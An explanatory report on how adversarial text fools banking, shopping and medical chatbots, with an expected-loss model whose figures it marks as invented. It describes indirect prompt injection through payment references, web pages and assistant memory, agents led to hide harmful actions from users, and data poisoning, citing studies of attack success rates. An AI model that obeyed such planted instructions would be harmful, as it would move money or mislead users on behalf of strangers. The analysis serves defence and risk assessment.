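# Chatbots in banking, shopping and medical advice, and the cost when hostile text fools them

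## How these chatbots work and how text fools them

Banks, shops and health services now offer their customers chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, and many people ask general assistants such as ChatGPT the same questions. Some of these programs, called *agents*, can also act through other software, for example to pay a bill, order a product or change account details. Most of the newer chatbots use a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer word by word from whatever text it receives.

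Such a model relies almost entirely on text, so anyone who can get text to it can try to steer it. *Adversarial text* is text written to make a language system misread it or do what the writer wants, against the interest of the user or the operator (the company that runs the chatbot). An *adversarial failure* is a harmful answer or action that adversarial text causes. In banking, shopping and medicine, the harm may be lost money, a worthless purchase or bad advice about a drug. How these systems work explains why such failures can happen, but not how often they do.

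### What reaches the model

On its own, a language model cannot look up data in a bank's database or remember earlier conversations, so other software has to supply that information. For each answer, the software assembles one text, the *context*, from the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any data it has looked up. The model receives only this text and continues it. In its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) are to give helpful, concise answers. A user asks what a company earned in one quarter, and the software fetches two documents on the company's results. All of this goes into the context, as does the user's next question.

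In this example, a customer asks her bank's assistant for her recent transactions, and nobody involved means any harm. Bold type marks the words a stranger could have written.

1. The bank's developers wrote the system prompt long before she logged in. It sets the tone, rules out some topics and describes the tools that the model may call on, one of which looks up transactions.
2. The customer types her question, and the software places it after the system prompt.
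3. The model has no transactions to report yet, so it outputs a short request for the lookup tool. Ordinary software, which has already checked her login, carries the request out.
4. The bank's database returns ten entries. Each has a date, an amount, **the name of the other party** and **a payment reference**. The bank's own systems produced the dates and amounts. On an incoming payment the reference came from whoever sent the money, and on a card payment the shop chose the name that appears.
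5. The software adds the ten entries to the context and runs the model again. The model now has the bank's instructions, the customer's question and **the strangers' words** in one piece, and it continues with a summary.
6. She asks a follow-up question. The whole text, **references included**, goes through the model once more.

Only the bank and the customer should give this assistant instructions. From step 5 on, however, the context also contains a few phrases written by people who may be strangers to both. Nearly all of those phrases will be ones like "rent" or "thanks for dinner", and with these the assistant works as intended.

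Hostile text can reach an assistant by routes other than payment references. An assistant that searches the web reads pages that anyone could have written, and one that reads email reads whatever arrives. Many assistants also have a memory feature, which saves facts about the user and adds them to later contexts. A February 2026 post by Microsoft's security researchers described companies trying to insert text about themselves into that memory. A button on a web page offers a summary, but its link opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message that also asks it to treat the company as a trusted source from then on. The companies were real businesses seeking publicity, and they included health and finance sites. According to Microsoft, the trick's success varied between assistants and over time.

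What a stranger can gain by fooling a chatbot depends on what the chatbot connects to. The table describes typical designs, and any one product will have only some of these connections.

| | Banking chatbot | Shopping chatbot | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | Balances, transactions, saved payees, the bank's help pages | Product listings, reviews, sellers' websites, past orders | The symptoms a user describes, health records, test results, medical web pages |
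| Can say | Where the money went, what a fee is for, whether a payment looks genuine | Which product to buy, whether a shop looks trustworthy | What a symptom may mean, whether to see a doctor, how to take a drug |
| Can do, if it is an agent | Make a payment, freeze a card, change contact details | Fill a basket, pay with a stored card, start a return | Book an appointment, message a clinic, renew a prescription |
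| Text a stranger may have written | Payment references, names of senders and shops, uploaded bills | Listings, reviews and sellers' pages, so most of what it reads | Web pages, documents that the user uploads or forwards |

A shopping chatbot is harder to shield from hostile text than a banking chatbot. A bank could keep payment references away from its model, though this would make the chatbot less useful. A shopping chatbot would have very little left to compare without the text that sellers and reviewers write. A medical chatbot can do harm even without tools if it gives the wrong dose and the patient acts on it.

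### From swapped words to planted instructions

Researchers were fooling language systems with text well before banking chatbots existed. Their early targets were classifiers, programs that sort text into a few categories (spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable review). *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) groups the attacks by the size of the change. Some alter characters, for instance with a deliberate misspelling, which a spell-checker can often catch. Others replace whole words, and still others add or rephrase sentences.

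The best-known example of word replacement comes from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, who built a program named TextFooler. Write *F* for the classifier and *X* for the original text. The program looks for an altered text *X′* such that

*F*(*X′*) ≠ *F*(*X*) and Sim(*X′*, *X*) ≥ *ε*,

where Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning and *ε* is the lowest score that still counts as the same message. In words, the label has to flip while the meaning stays put. TextFooler got there by exchanging the words that weighed most with the classifier for near-synonyms. It needed no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, though it did need to query it many times and see its confidence scores.

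One target was BERT, then among the strongest language models. The attack cut its accuracy on five classification tasks from between 86 and 98 percent to between 7 and 19 percent. On long film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9 to 13.6 percent after the program changed 6.1 percent of the words, or about thirteen words in a review of average length. According to the paper's introduction, almost all the attacked models ended up below 10 percent, but BERT did so on only one of the five tasks. Human judges still sorted the altered texts correctly.

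These word-level tricks work less well against newer systems. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they succeeded in at most 3.9 percent of attempts on fact-checking systems built around modern language models, while rewriting whole sentences succeeded in roughly 20 to 40 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because those attacks had to be developed on stand-in models.

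Chatbots follow instructions in plain language, which made a new kind of attack possible. It takes far less technical skill than fooling a classifier, and it can do more than make the model mislabel something. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users reported that they could get round its restrictions, usually by describing an imaginary situation in which the restrictions did not apply. A *jailbreak* is a user's message that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Around the same time, researchers showed that users could make applications built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, drop their assigned task or reveal their hidden instructions. This is called *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions placed in its context by someone with no right to give them.

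In all of these cases the person typing was the attacker, and the operator was usually the one with something to lose. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the instructions come from someone other than the user. An attacker could put them on a web page or in an email and wait for an innocent user's assistant to fetch them. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. The researchers tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and could summarise a web page open beside it in Microsoft's browser. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors still affected the model. Further demonstrations, on live products and the researchers' own test applications, covered what an attacker might want, such as slanted summaries, concealed sources or requests for a user's passwords.

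The paper showed that the attack was possible. It gave examples but no success rates, and the researchers tested the attack only on themselves. But it also showed that the danger extends beyond curious users to ordinary ones, which is what matters most to someone who only wants to see last week's payments.

Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) says that in a jailbreak the user's text overrides the operator's instructions, while in prompt injection text from a tool overrides the user's. NIST classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", a category that also includes prompt injection by the user. For a customer, the simpler and more useful distinction is whether she or someone else wrote the hostile text.

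### Poisoned training data and ordinary scam pages

Two related problems are often confused with prompt injection. One is *data poisoning*, in which someone plants false or hostile text in the material used to train a model. Developers collect training text from all over the web, and NIST points out that this gives attackers a great many places to plant such text. It also says that poisoning a fairly small share of the data may be enough, for example, to make a model give bad summaries whenever a certain phrase appears. Poisoned data changes the model during training, so it can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas an injected instruction affects only conversations whose context contains it. Taking down the poisoned page after training doesn't repair the model.

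Chatbot memory makes the distinction between prompt injection and model poisoning slightly less clear. Microsoft calls recommendations planted in that memory "AI Recommendation Poisoning", and they do persist. But the model itself is unchanged, and the planted text sits in one user's saved notes, which the user can delete. This report therefore counts it as prompt injection.

The other neighbour of adversarial text is the scam page that ranks well in search. A fake shop with low prices and invented reviews is aimed at human shoppers, but a chatbot that finds the page may accurately summarise its false claims, as a hurried person might. The page contains no instruction to the model, and if its author wrote it for people, it falls outside the definition of adversarial text. Microsoft draws a similar distinction between the older manipulation of search engines, which targets rankings through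 links and indexing, and the newer kind, which targets the assistant itself. Attackers can easily combine the two, and Greshake and colleagues already expected them to use search-ranking tricks to get their hostile pages fetched. Some pages are harder to classify because they give no orders but make claims written for a chatbot to repeat. Whether they count as adversarial depends on what the author intended, which is often hard to establish.

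### Why the model has no firm boundary

The bank's software stores the payment reference in a separate field. Why, then, does the model sometimes follow instructions written in that field instead of only reporting what it contains?

The name "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, suggests a comparison with SQL injection, a much older way of breaking into websites. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into such a command, so a visitor who types SQL where a surname should go can make the database run it. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, which NIST calls "a similar flaw" to the one behind SQL injection.

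David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection can. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. He grants that this looks like data running as a command, as in SQL injection. But developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the database a command with a gap in it and sending the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never runs that text, because it handles commands and stored values in different ways. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model predicts what comes next from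 everything so far, and nothing in that process restricts instructions to one part of the text.

From this he concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. His argument depends on how current models work, so a different design could in principle weaken it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one that marks each token internally as instruction or data from the model's first layer onward. His account seems right for the chatbots that banks and shops can buy today.

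Developers give those models some help by wrapping each part of the context in tags that name its source, such as system, user or tool, and by training them to rank the sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, ranks the system prompt first, the user second, and text from web pages, searches and retrieved documents last. In a March 2026 post on the rules it writes for its models, OpenAI describes a "Chain of Command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers and from users. The company traces jailbreaks, leaks of private information and prompt injection to a single cause, writing in a post on this training that "the model may follow the wrong instruction".

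However, tags distinguish only a few kinds of message, and everything within one kind ranks equally, as *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* points out. In the banking example, the bank vouches for the amount, but a stranger typed the reference. Both arrive as tool output, so they rank equally.

Models also don't reliably separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) placed test commands inside material that models were only supposed to process. The best model followed more than a quarter of the commands, and the worst followed almost all of them. Within a model family, the more capable model tended to do worse. The models tested are now old, and the test had to use the system and user parts of the context as a rough stand-in for instructions and data.

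In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest that the tags fail because how a passage sounds can outweigh its label. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which source the model takes a passage to come from. They then relabelled an entire harmless conversation about gardening as the user's words. For the passages of the model's own reasoning, the probes still gave an average probability of 85 percent that the source was the model's reasoning, against 2 percent for the user.

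Attacks also succeed more often when this confusion is stronger. The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data and sorted them by how strongly the probes showed confusion about the source. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wants, was 2 percent in the least confused group and 70 percent in the most confused. This is only a correlation, but in a separate test they reworded hostile text to remove its familiar style while keeping its argument. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

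This fits another result in the same paper. All but one of the models failed in at most 2 percent of attempts when the attack was a plain, familiar injection hidden in a web page, but they failed in 56 to 70 percent when the text imitated a more trusted source. Ye and colleagues infer that the models have mostly learned to recognise known attacks, not to respect the boundary. A low attack success rate therefore depends as much on which attacks someone tried as on the model, and even a 2 percent rate is a risk if an attacker can try a thousand times. Operators add *guardrails*, which are filters or rules around a model meant to block harmful inputs, answers or actions, but they need to test how well these work.

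### The confused deputy

A misread sentence matters more when the program that misreads it has the power to act. Computer security has called such a program a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*. It tells what he called "a nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. The company had a compiler, a program that turns code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with its notes.

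The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters", because it held one authority from the company and another from the user, and had no way to track which it was using. A *confused deputy* is a program with authority that somebody else can trick it into misusing. Hardy proposed attaching each permission to the particular file it is for. The compiler would then write its statistics with the company's permission and the user's notes with the user's, and could never mix them up.

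A bank's assistant is a deputy that acts for at least the bank and the customer, and it also reads text from outsiders. A stranger who writes a payment reference can't see the customer's account or move money from it, but the assistant that reads the reference may be able to do both. David C therefore prefers to think of prompt injection as an attack on a deputy, though one that is "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler became safe once each request carried the right authority, but a language model blends all its sources before it produces any output, so no one can tell from the output whose instructions it followed. David C advises designers to assume that anyone who can write to the model might get to use every tool it has.

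That rule makes it possible to judge a design before anyone attacks it. If the assistant in the example can only look up transactions, a hostile reference can at worst distort what the customer reads. If the assistant also has a payment tool, with no separate check on its use, the reference could make it send a payment.

### Adversarial failure and ordinary error

Chatbots can go wrong even when no one attacks them. Greshake and colleagues list several such cases from the months before their paper: Microsoft limited Bing Chat's conversations because of its unsettling replies, search chatbots got facts wrong, and chatbots cited each other's false claims. If a medical chatbot mixes up two drugs and gives the wrong dose, the patient may become just as ill from this ordinary error as from an attack.

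An attacker looks for a model's weak spot, picks the answer he wants there, and can send the same words again once they work. Ordinary errors turn up wherever the model happens to be weak, and an operator can estimate how common they are by checking a sample of typical questions. But accuracy on that sample is a poor guide to how the model will perform under attack. BERT's accuracy on the same film reviews was 90.9 percent before an attack and 13.6 percent after it.

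A customer can't tell an attack from an ordinary error by looking at the assistant's summary. If a payment is missing, only a record of the context can show whether somebody's words caused the omission, and those words may be innocent. Suppose her sister sends money twice by mistake and writes "ignore the last one" as the second reference, and the assistant leaves the first payment out of its list. This is an ordinary error because nobody set out to fool the assistant, but it still treated data as an instruction, which is the weakness an attacker would use.

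## The argument that reliance raises the cost of a fooled chatbot

A bank's assistant that obeys instructions a stranger has written in a payment reference has the same weakness whether ten customers use it or ten million. The harm depends on factors outside the model: how many people ask, whether they believe the answer, what the software can do on its own, and whether anyone can reverse it. Growing reliance on chatbots tends to make all four worse. Writing the argument as a multiplication of these factors shows which parts of it are strong and which are guesswork.

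### Expected loss

Over a given period, the expected loss from adversarial failures is

*L* = *N* × *e* × *a* × *u* × (*H* − *R*)

Here *N* is the number of conversations, *e* is the share with hostile text in the context, and *a* is the attack success rate in those conversations. The Share of fooled cases in which the user acts on the result is *u*. *H* is the average harm per case, and *R* is the average amount the victim gets back. When an agent acts by itself, nobody checks for a misreading before the payment goes through, so *u* is close to one.

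All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Chatbot that only answers | Chatbot that can also pay | Paying chatbot that people rely on more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share exposed to hostile text | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Attack success rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share acted on | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Harm per case | $500 | $500 | $800 |
| Recovered per case | $200 | $200 | $200 |
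| Expected loss a month | $3,000 | $15,000 | $180,000 |

For the chatbot that only answers questions, 1,000 conversations contain hostile text, and it gives a bad answer in 50 of them. Ten customers act on the bad answer and lose $300 each. If the same chatbot has a payment tool, all 50 cases become payments. With heavier reliance, there are 300 payments, and each costs the customer $600.

The loss grows sixtyfold from left to right, although the model gets no easier to fool. The number of conversations triples, which should roughly triple the benefit too, so the loss per conversation is the fairer figure. That figure rises twentyfold, from 0.3 cents to 6 cents.

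Because the formula multiplies averages, it understates the loss if the people who trust the chatbot most also have the most savings or are the least able to spot a fraud. Medical harm is also hard to measure in dollars. One can count it in days of illness instead, but then *R* is usually near zero, because a refund doesn't reverse the harm from a wrong dose.

### What reliance changes

More users means a larger *N*, but belief is harder to measure. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or producing a medical report, using an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a one-time warning at the start, 8.6 percent said yes or were unsure. An alert that interrupted the work raised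 this to 25 percent. Participants rated the medical task the most dangerous, yet they noticed something in only 7.3 percent of cases.

Li and colleagues think delegation is the reason. People who have handed over a task wonder whether it is finished, rather than whether it is safe, as they would with an unexpected email. That explanation is plausible, but the figures measure only whether people noticed the trick, and someone who noticed nothing may still ignore the advice. The figures also don't show how many of the same people would have caught the same trick on a web page.

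Giving an agent authority to act pushes *u* towards one. It also raises *H* if the agent can reach more money than the customer would have spent on a chatbot's advice. In principle, a customer who watches the agent can bring *u* back down. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with *dark patterns*, designs meant to steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. Supervision helped people and agents avoid the traps, but the supervisors' attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and the work took more mental effort. A confirmation button therefore offers some protection, though probably less than one would expect from a design diagram.

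An attacker can also try to hide the attack from the customer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which a winning attack generally had to make an agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for the most robust model to 8.5 percent for the least. Entrants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen in practice.

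Concealment affects *R*. A bank can often stop a payment that the customer reports within the hour. But if the assistant's summary leaves the payment out, the customer may not notice it until a statement arrives weeks later.

The attack success rate *a* depends on the model, its guardrails and the attacker's skill. Reliance affects *a* only indirectly, through how skilled the attackers are. It also affects how often they attack.

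### What the attacker stands to gain

Someone has to write the hostile text and get it in front of the model, and that person usually wants to be paid. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses this to explain why so few people suffer harm online even though so many ignore security advice. An attack for money continues only if

E{*G*} − *C* > 0,

where E{*G*} is the average gain over all attempts, including the failures, and *C* is the full cost. The cost covers finding victims and turning access into cash as well as the attack itself. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of someone's dog. This may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

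In the invented example, suppose a campaign costs $5,000 a month and the attacker keeps $200 from each victim. Against the chatbot that only answers, ten victims bring in $2,000, so the attacker loses money and stops, and the $3,000 of expected loss in the table disappears. Against the chatbot that can pay, 50 victims bring in $10,000, and the campaign is worth running. Besides multiplying the loss by five, the payment tool makes an unprofitable attack profitable. At the heaviest level of reliance, the income is $60,000, which would attract competing attackers and push *e* up further.

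This is probably the most important effect of reliance and the hardest to quantify, because attackers don't publish what they earn and spend. It applies only to attackers who want money, so the inequality doesn't constrain someone who wants to promote a quack cure or simply to hurt people.

Much depends on whether the attack scales. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, or *C*(2*N*) ≪ 2*C*(*N*), where *N* is now the number of people attacked. A product page containing hostile text is scalable because it costs the attacker the same whether ten or ten thousand shopping assistants read it. A payment reference is less scalable because it reaches only one customer, and the attacker needs another transfer (of as little as one cent) and another set of account details for each additional customer.

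According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who must spend effort on each victim need victims whose wealth is both visible from outside and held by a few people. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 tries to break even. He then has to find an outward sign that is 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among everyone else, and few such signs exist. An agent that reads its owner's balance could make the search easier if hostile text can get it to identify the worthwhile targets.

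*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared scams written by people with scams written by language models, all aimed at an agent built on a small model. The human-written scams succeeded 84.3 percent of the time, and the best machine-written ones 31.3 percent. The machine-written scams had obvious flaws, such as asking for an absurd sum at the outset. The test covered only one small target, and better models may close the gap, but the result suggests that a skilled writer's time is still a real part of *C*.

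An attacker who hires a skilled writer pays only once if the text can be reused. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that, because a new attack costs a lot to develop, mass attackers keep using a few easy ones and are slow to adopt new ones. They checked these predictions against a large set of recorded attacks on ordinary software. If people who attack chatbots behave the same way, a service may see no attacks for a long time and then receive a great many copies of one text, so a quiet period is weak evidence that the service is safe.

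An attacker must also find a way to profit from fooling a chatbot. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated agents that trade shares for their owners and fed them invented news. Posting a false story costs next to nothing. In a replay of two months of real prices, each story in one kind of campaign led an agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker chose. But profiting from those trades requires capital and a broker, and Wang and Saxena assumed an attacker with neither.

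The fooled agents didn't reliably lose money. Agents that read a steady stream of false good news ended up $1,309 better off on average than agents that read none, on an account of $10,000. Much of that difference came from one share that rose a lot, and the fooled agents also had deeper temporary losses. The result is still a useful warning about the formula, because an attack success rate measures only how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the harm has to be measured separately.

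### Many services on one model

Expected loss is an average, so it doesn't measure whether losses arrive one at a time or all together. If 20 banks each face a 5 percent chance every month that someone fools their assistant with a hostile text (these numbers are also invented), the pattern of losses depends on whether the banks share a system. If they use unrelated systems that fail independently, at least one assistant is fooled in about 64 percent of months, and all 20 are practically never fooled at once. If they all use the same model and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, all 20 assistants are fooled in one month out of 20 on average, and none are fooled in the other 19. In both cases, an average of one assistant is fooled per month.

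The shared model is worse if a bad month overwhelms the people who trace and reverse payments, because *R* then falls for everyone. It is also more attractive to attack, because an attacker can use one text to make money at 20 banks for little more than the cost of attacking one bank. However, the developer can protect all 20 with a single repair.

Researchers call this kind of dependence *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a field planted with one crop that a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that kind.

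In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose accuracy is *θ*<sub>H</sub>, or buy a ranking from an algorithm with accuracy *θ*<sub>A</sub>. Two human evaluators make independent mistakes, while two firms that buy the algorithm's ranking receive exactly the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Under two fairly natural conditions on how rankings go wrong, the theorem holds that for any *θ*<sub>H</sub> there is some *θ*<sub>A</sub> > *θ*<sub>H</sub> at which

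- each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, and
- both firms would hire better people, on average, if both used their human evaluators.

This happens because whichever firm chooses second from a shared list gets the list's second name, along with any mistakes that put it there. A fresh ranking would have given that firm an independent look at the remaining people. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than a human, losing that independent look outweighs the gain in accuracy. But either firm would make itself worse off if it alone gave up the algorithm to restore it.

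This theorem doesn't carry over to chatbots directly, because two banks' assistants aren't competing for the same candidate and the theorem's model includes no attacker. Its point about incentives still applies. A bank acts sensibly when it picks the most accurate model on the market, but its own accounts don't show the harm from making the same choice as everyone else. Even in hiring, the size of that harm is open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

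*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence for language models. It measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and also for more accurate models. So choosing a different supplier helps, but perhaps less than a bank would hope if all the suppliers it is considering offer accurate models.

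Attacks also carry over between models, mostly from more robust models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 44 to 81 percent of tries against each of the others. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, never worked on Opus. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Entrants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next, which may inflate these figures. Even so, if twenty banks use models from four suppliers, their risks of being fooled are clearly not independent.

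Several services can also fail together because they read the same text. In 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the main US share index lost $136 billion in value within three minutes, though no chatbots were involved. In Wang and Saxena's own tests, an invented headline mixed in with real ones changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46 to 72 percent of trials, but they had picked their twelve strongest stories for these tests.

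### Staff and search engines get fooled too

Criminals deceived bank employees long before chatbots existed, and anyone can reach a fake shop through a search engine. The relevant figure is therefore the difference between the expected loss with the chatbot and the expected loss with whatever people would otherwise use. If a call centre would lose $15,000 a month to the same criminals, the paying chatbot in the example causes no extra loss.

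Experiments have had mixed results on whether agents are easier to fool than people. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents and people the same tasks on websites with dark patterns. The dark patterns fooled the agents in 55 to 79 percent of tasks and the people in 31 to 33 percent. Invented signs of popularity, such as a claim that many others are viewing an item, fooled most of the agents about 90 percent of the time and people 18 percent of the time. In *SusBench*, however, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) found that 29 people and five agents had similar weaknesses. Both groups avoided pre-ticked options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, and invented signs of popularity more than 85 percent of the time.

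The two studies disagree most about invented claims of popularity, which usually fooled the agents in the first study but rarely did in the second. The teams used different agents and websites, and Cuvin and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their artificial tasks based on a trial agent's results, which may have biased those tasks against agents. But agents did nearly as badly on copies of real websites. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may do better or worse.

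Phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, offers another comparison. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites simulations in which such messages fooled roughly 9 to 20 percent of people, and reports that email agents failed more than 97 percent of the time under the worst system prompts. But this compares agents at their worst with the average person. The more useful finding is that an operator can ruin an agent's judgement with a few badly chosen sentences in the system prompt.

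None of this shows that chatbots are generally more gullible than people. The better reply to the objection is that copies of a model differ much less than clerks do. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, who is in a different mood or has just had a fraud warning from a colleague. Copies of a model still aren't perfectly predictable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time.

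A search engine's list of links leaves customers to compare sources and notice an odd web address, whereas a chatbot does that work where they can't see it and gives them one conclusion. The chatbot may do it better than a tired customer would, or it may lend credibility to a claim that the customer would have distrusted on the original page.

To settle this, researchers would have to give the same tasks and the same hostile material to three groups: trained staff helping customers, customers with a search engine, and customers with the chatbot. They would then have to compare money lost as well as errors. Cuvin and Guo's teams tested ordinary web users on dark patterns, which are designed for human eyes, so their experiments included neither trained staff nor hidden text that only a machine would read.

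### Fraud controls limit the damage

Banks have spent decades limiting what a thief can take. Herley points out that most bank transactions are reversible, so someone with a stolen password still needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the transfer and forwards the money in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. There is no obvious reason why fooling a chatbot would let a thief avoid that limit.

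The formula shows that this objection is strong. Suppose the bank lets the paying chatbot send at most $50 without further checks. The model is as easy to fool as before, but 50 cases now cost $2,500 a month even if none of the money is recovered. That is less than the table gives for the chatbot that can't pay at all. The attacker takes in at most $2,500 against costs of $5,000, and so gives up.

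Proponents reply that such controls cover only some of what people now ask chatbots about. A bank can cap a transfer, but nobody can set a similar limit on the harm from advice to stop taking a heart drug. Fraud software may not distinguish a customer who asks the assistant whether an investment is genuine, then sends the money herself through the normal login, from any other customer. A refund often only shifts the loss to someone else. If the bank repays the customer while the thief keeps the money, *R* is high for the customer but zero for the customer and bank combined.

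Recovery rates would decide the question. A bank could compare frauds of similar size with and without a chatbot, looking at the share of the money it recovered and the number of days before anyone noticed. Similar rates would mean that the existing controls work as well when a chatbot is involved.

### Going without also costs something

A person who refuses to ask a chatbot about a rash may do nothing about it rather than see a doctor. A customer without an assistant may keep paying for a subscription she has forgotten. The formula leaves out these losses.

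The benefits the example leaves out could easily be larger than the losses it includes. If each conversation is worth ten cents to the user, the paying chatbot brings in $100,000 of benefit a month against $15,000 of loss. Even at the heaviest level of reliance, the benefit is $300,000 and the loss $180,000. These totals are less reassuring than they look, though, because 300 people lose $600 each while the benefit is spread over three million conversations.

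An operator can usually restrict a chatbot without removing it. It can let the chatbot answer questions but not make payments, or allow payments up to a cap, so each tool the chatbot can use needs its own justification. A medical service might find that explaining test results does a lot of good at little risk, but that renewing prescriptions without a pharmacist does not. A chatbot's value to the user also depends on the alternative. It may be worse than seeing a nearby doctor but much better than nothing for someone who can't get an appointment.

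A randomised trial could measure the chatbot's benefits and ordinary errors by giving some people access to it and others the usual service, then following their health or spending for a year. It would probably miss attacks, because attackers have little reason to target a few thousand participants. To include attacks, the researchers would have to plant hostile text themselves, with the participants' consent and with harmless stand-ins for the stolen payment or the wrong dose.

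## Deployments, usage figures and studies of users

The number of conversations is the factor in the expected-loss formula that companies like to announce, but they seldom give it in a form that can be put into the formula. The share of people who act on a bad answer has to come from surveys and experiments. Health has the best evidence of both kinds. Shopping has plenty of traffic data but little on what shoppers do with the advice they get, and banking has mostly totals that banks publish about themselves.

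### Banking

Large banks put chatbots in their apps well before ChatGPT appeared. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), estimates that over 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The ten largest US commercial banks all had one. The report describes this as 37 percent of the population, which is correct only if "population" means adults. It also gives a projection of 110.9 million users by 2026.

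Much of the industry then used rule-based chatbots, which match a keyword or a menu choice to a preset reply. Text that a stranger puts in a payment reference can't make such a program do anything new, because the program can only pick from its list. Many of those 98 million people therefore faced no risk of prompt injection. But some of the older chatbots could already do things that would be useful to a thief. Capital One said that its chatbot Eno, launched in 2017, could pay a bill, replace a card, change personal details and add an authorised user to an account. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant could move money between accounts and pay other people through Zelle, a US transfer service. A bank that puts a language model in front of the same functions exposes them to prompt injection.

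In October 2022, Wells Fargo announced Fargo, a newer kind of assistant that uses language models on Google's cloud to process what customers type and tailor the replies. When the CFPB wrote its report, Morgan Stanley was testing a GPT-4 chatbot for its financial advisers, so clients dealt with a trained person rather than directly with the model.

Bank of America publishes unusually detailed figures for Erica, the assistant it launched in 2018. Erica helps customers check balances, follow their spending and spot unusual transactions, according to the trade publication Banking Exchange. The bank's release *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026) reports 20.6 million Erica users and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025, or about 34 per user, which is fewer than three a month. A later Bank of America fact sheet reports nearly 200 million interactions a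 quarter, up from a quarterly average of about 175 million in 2025.

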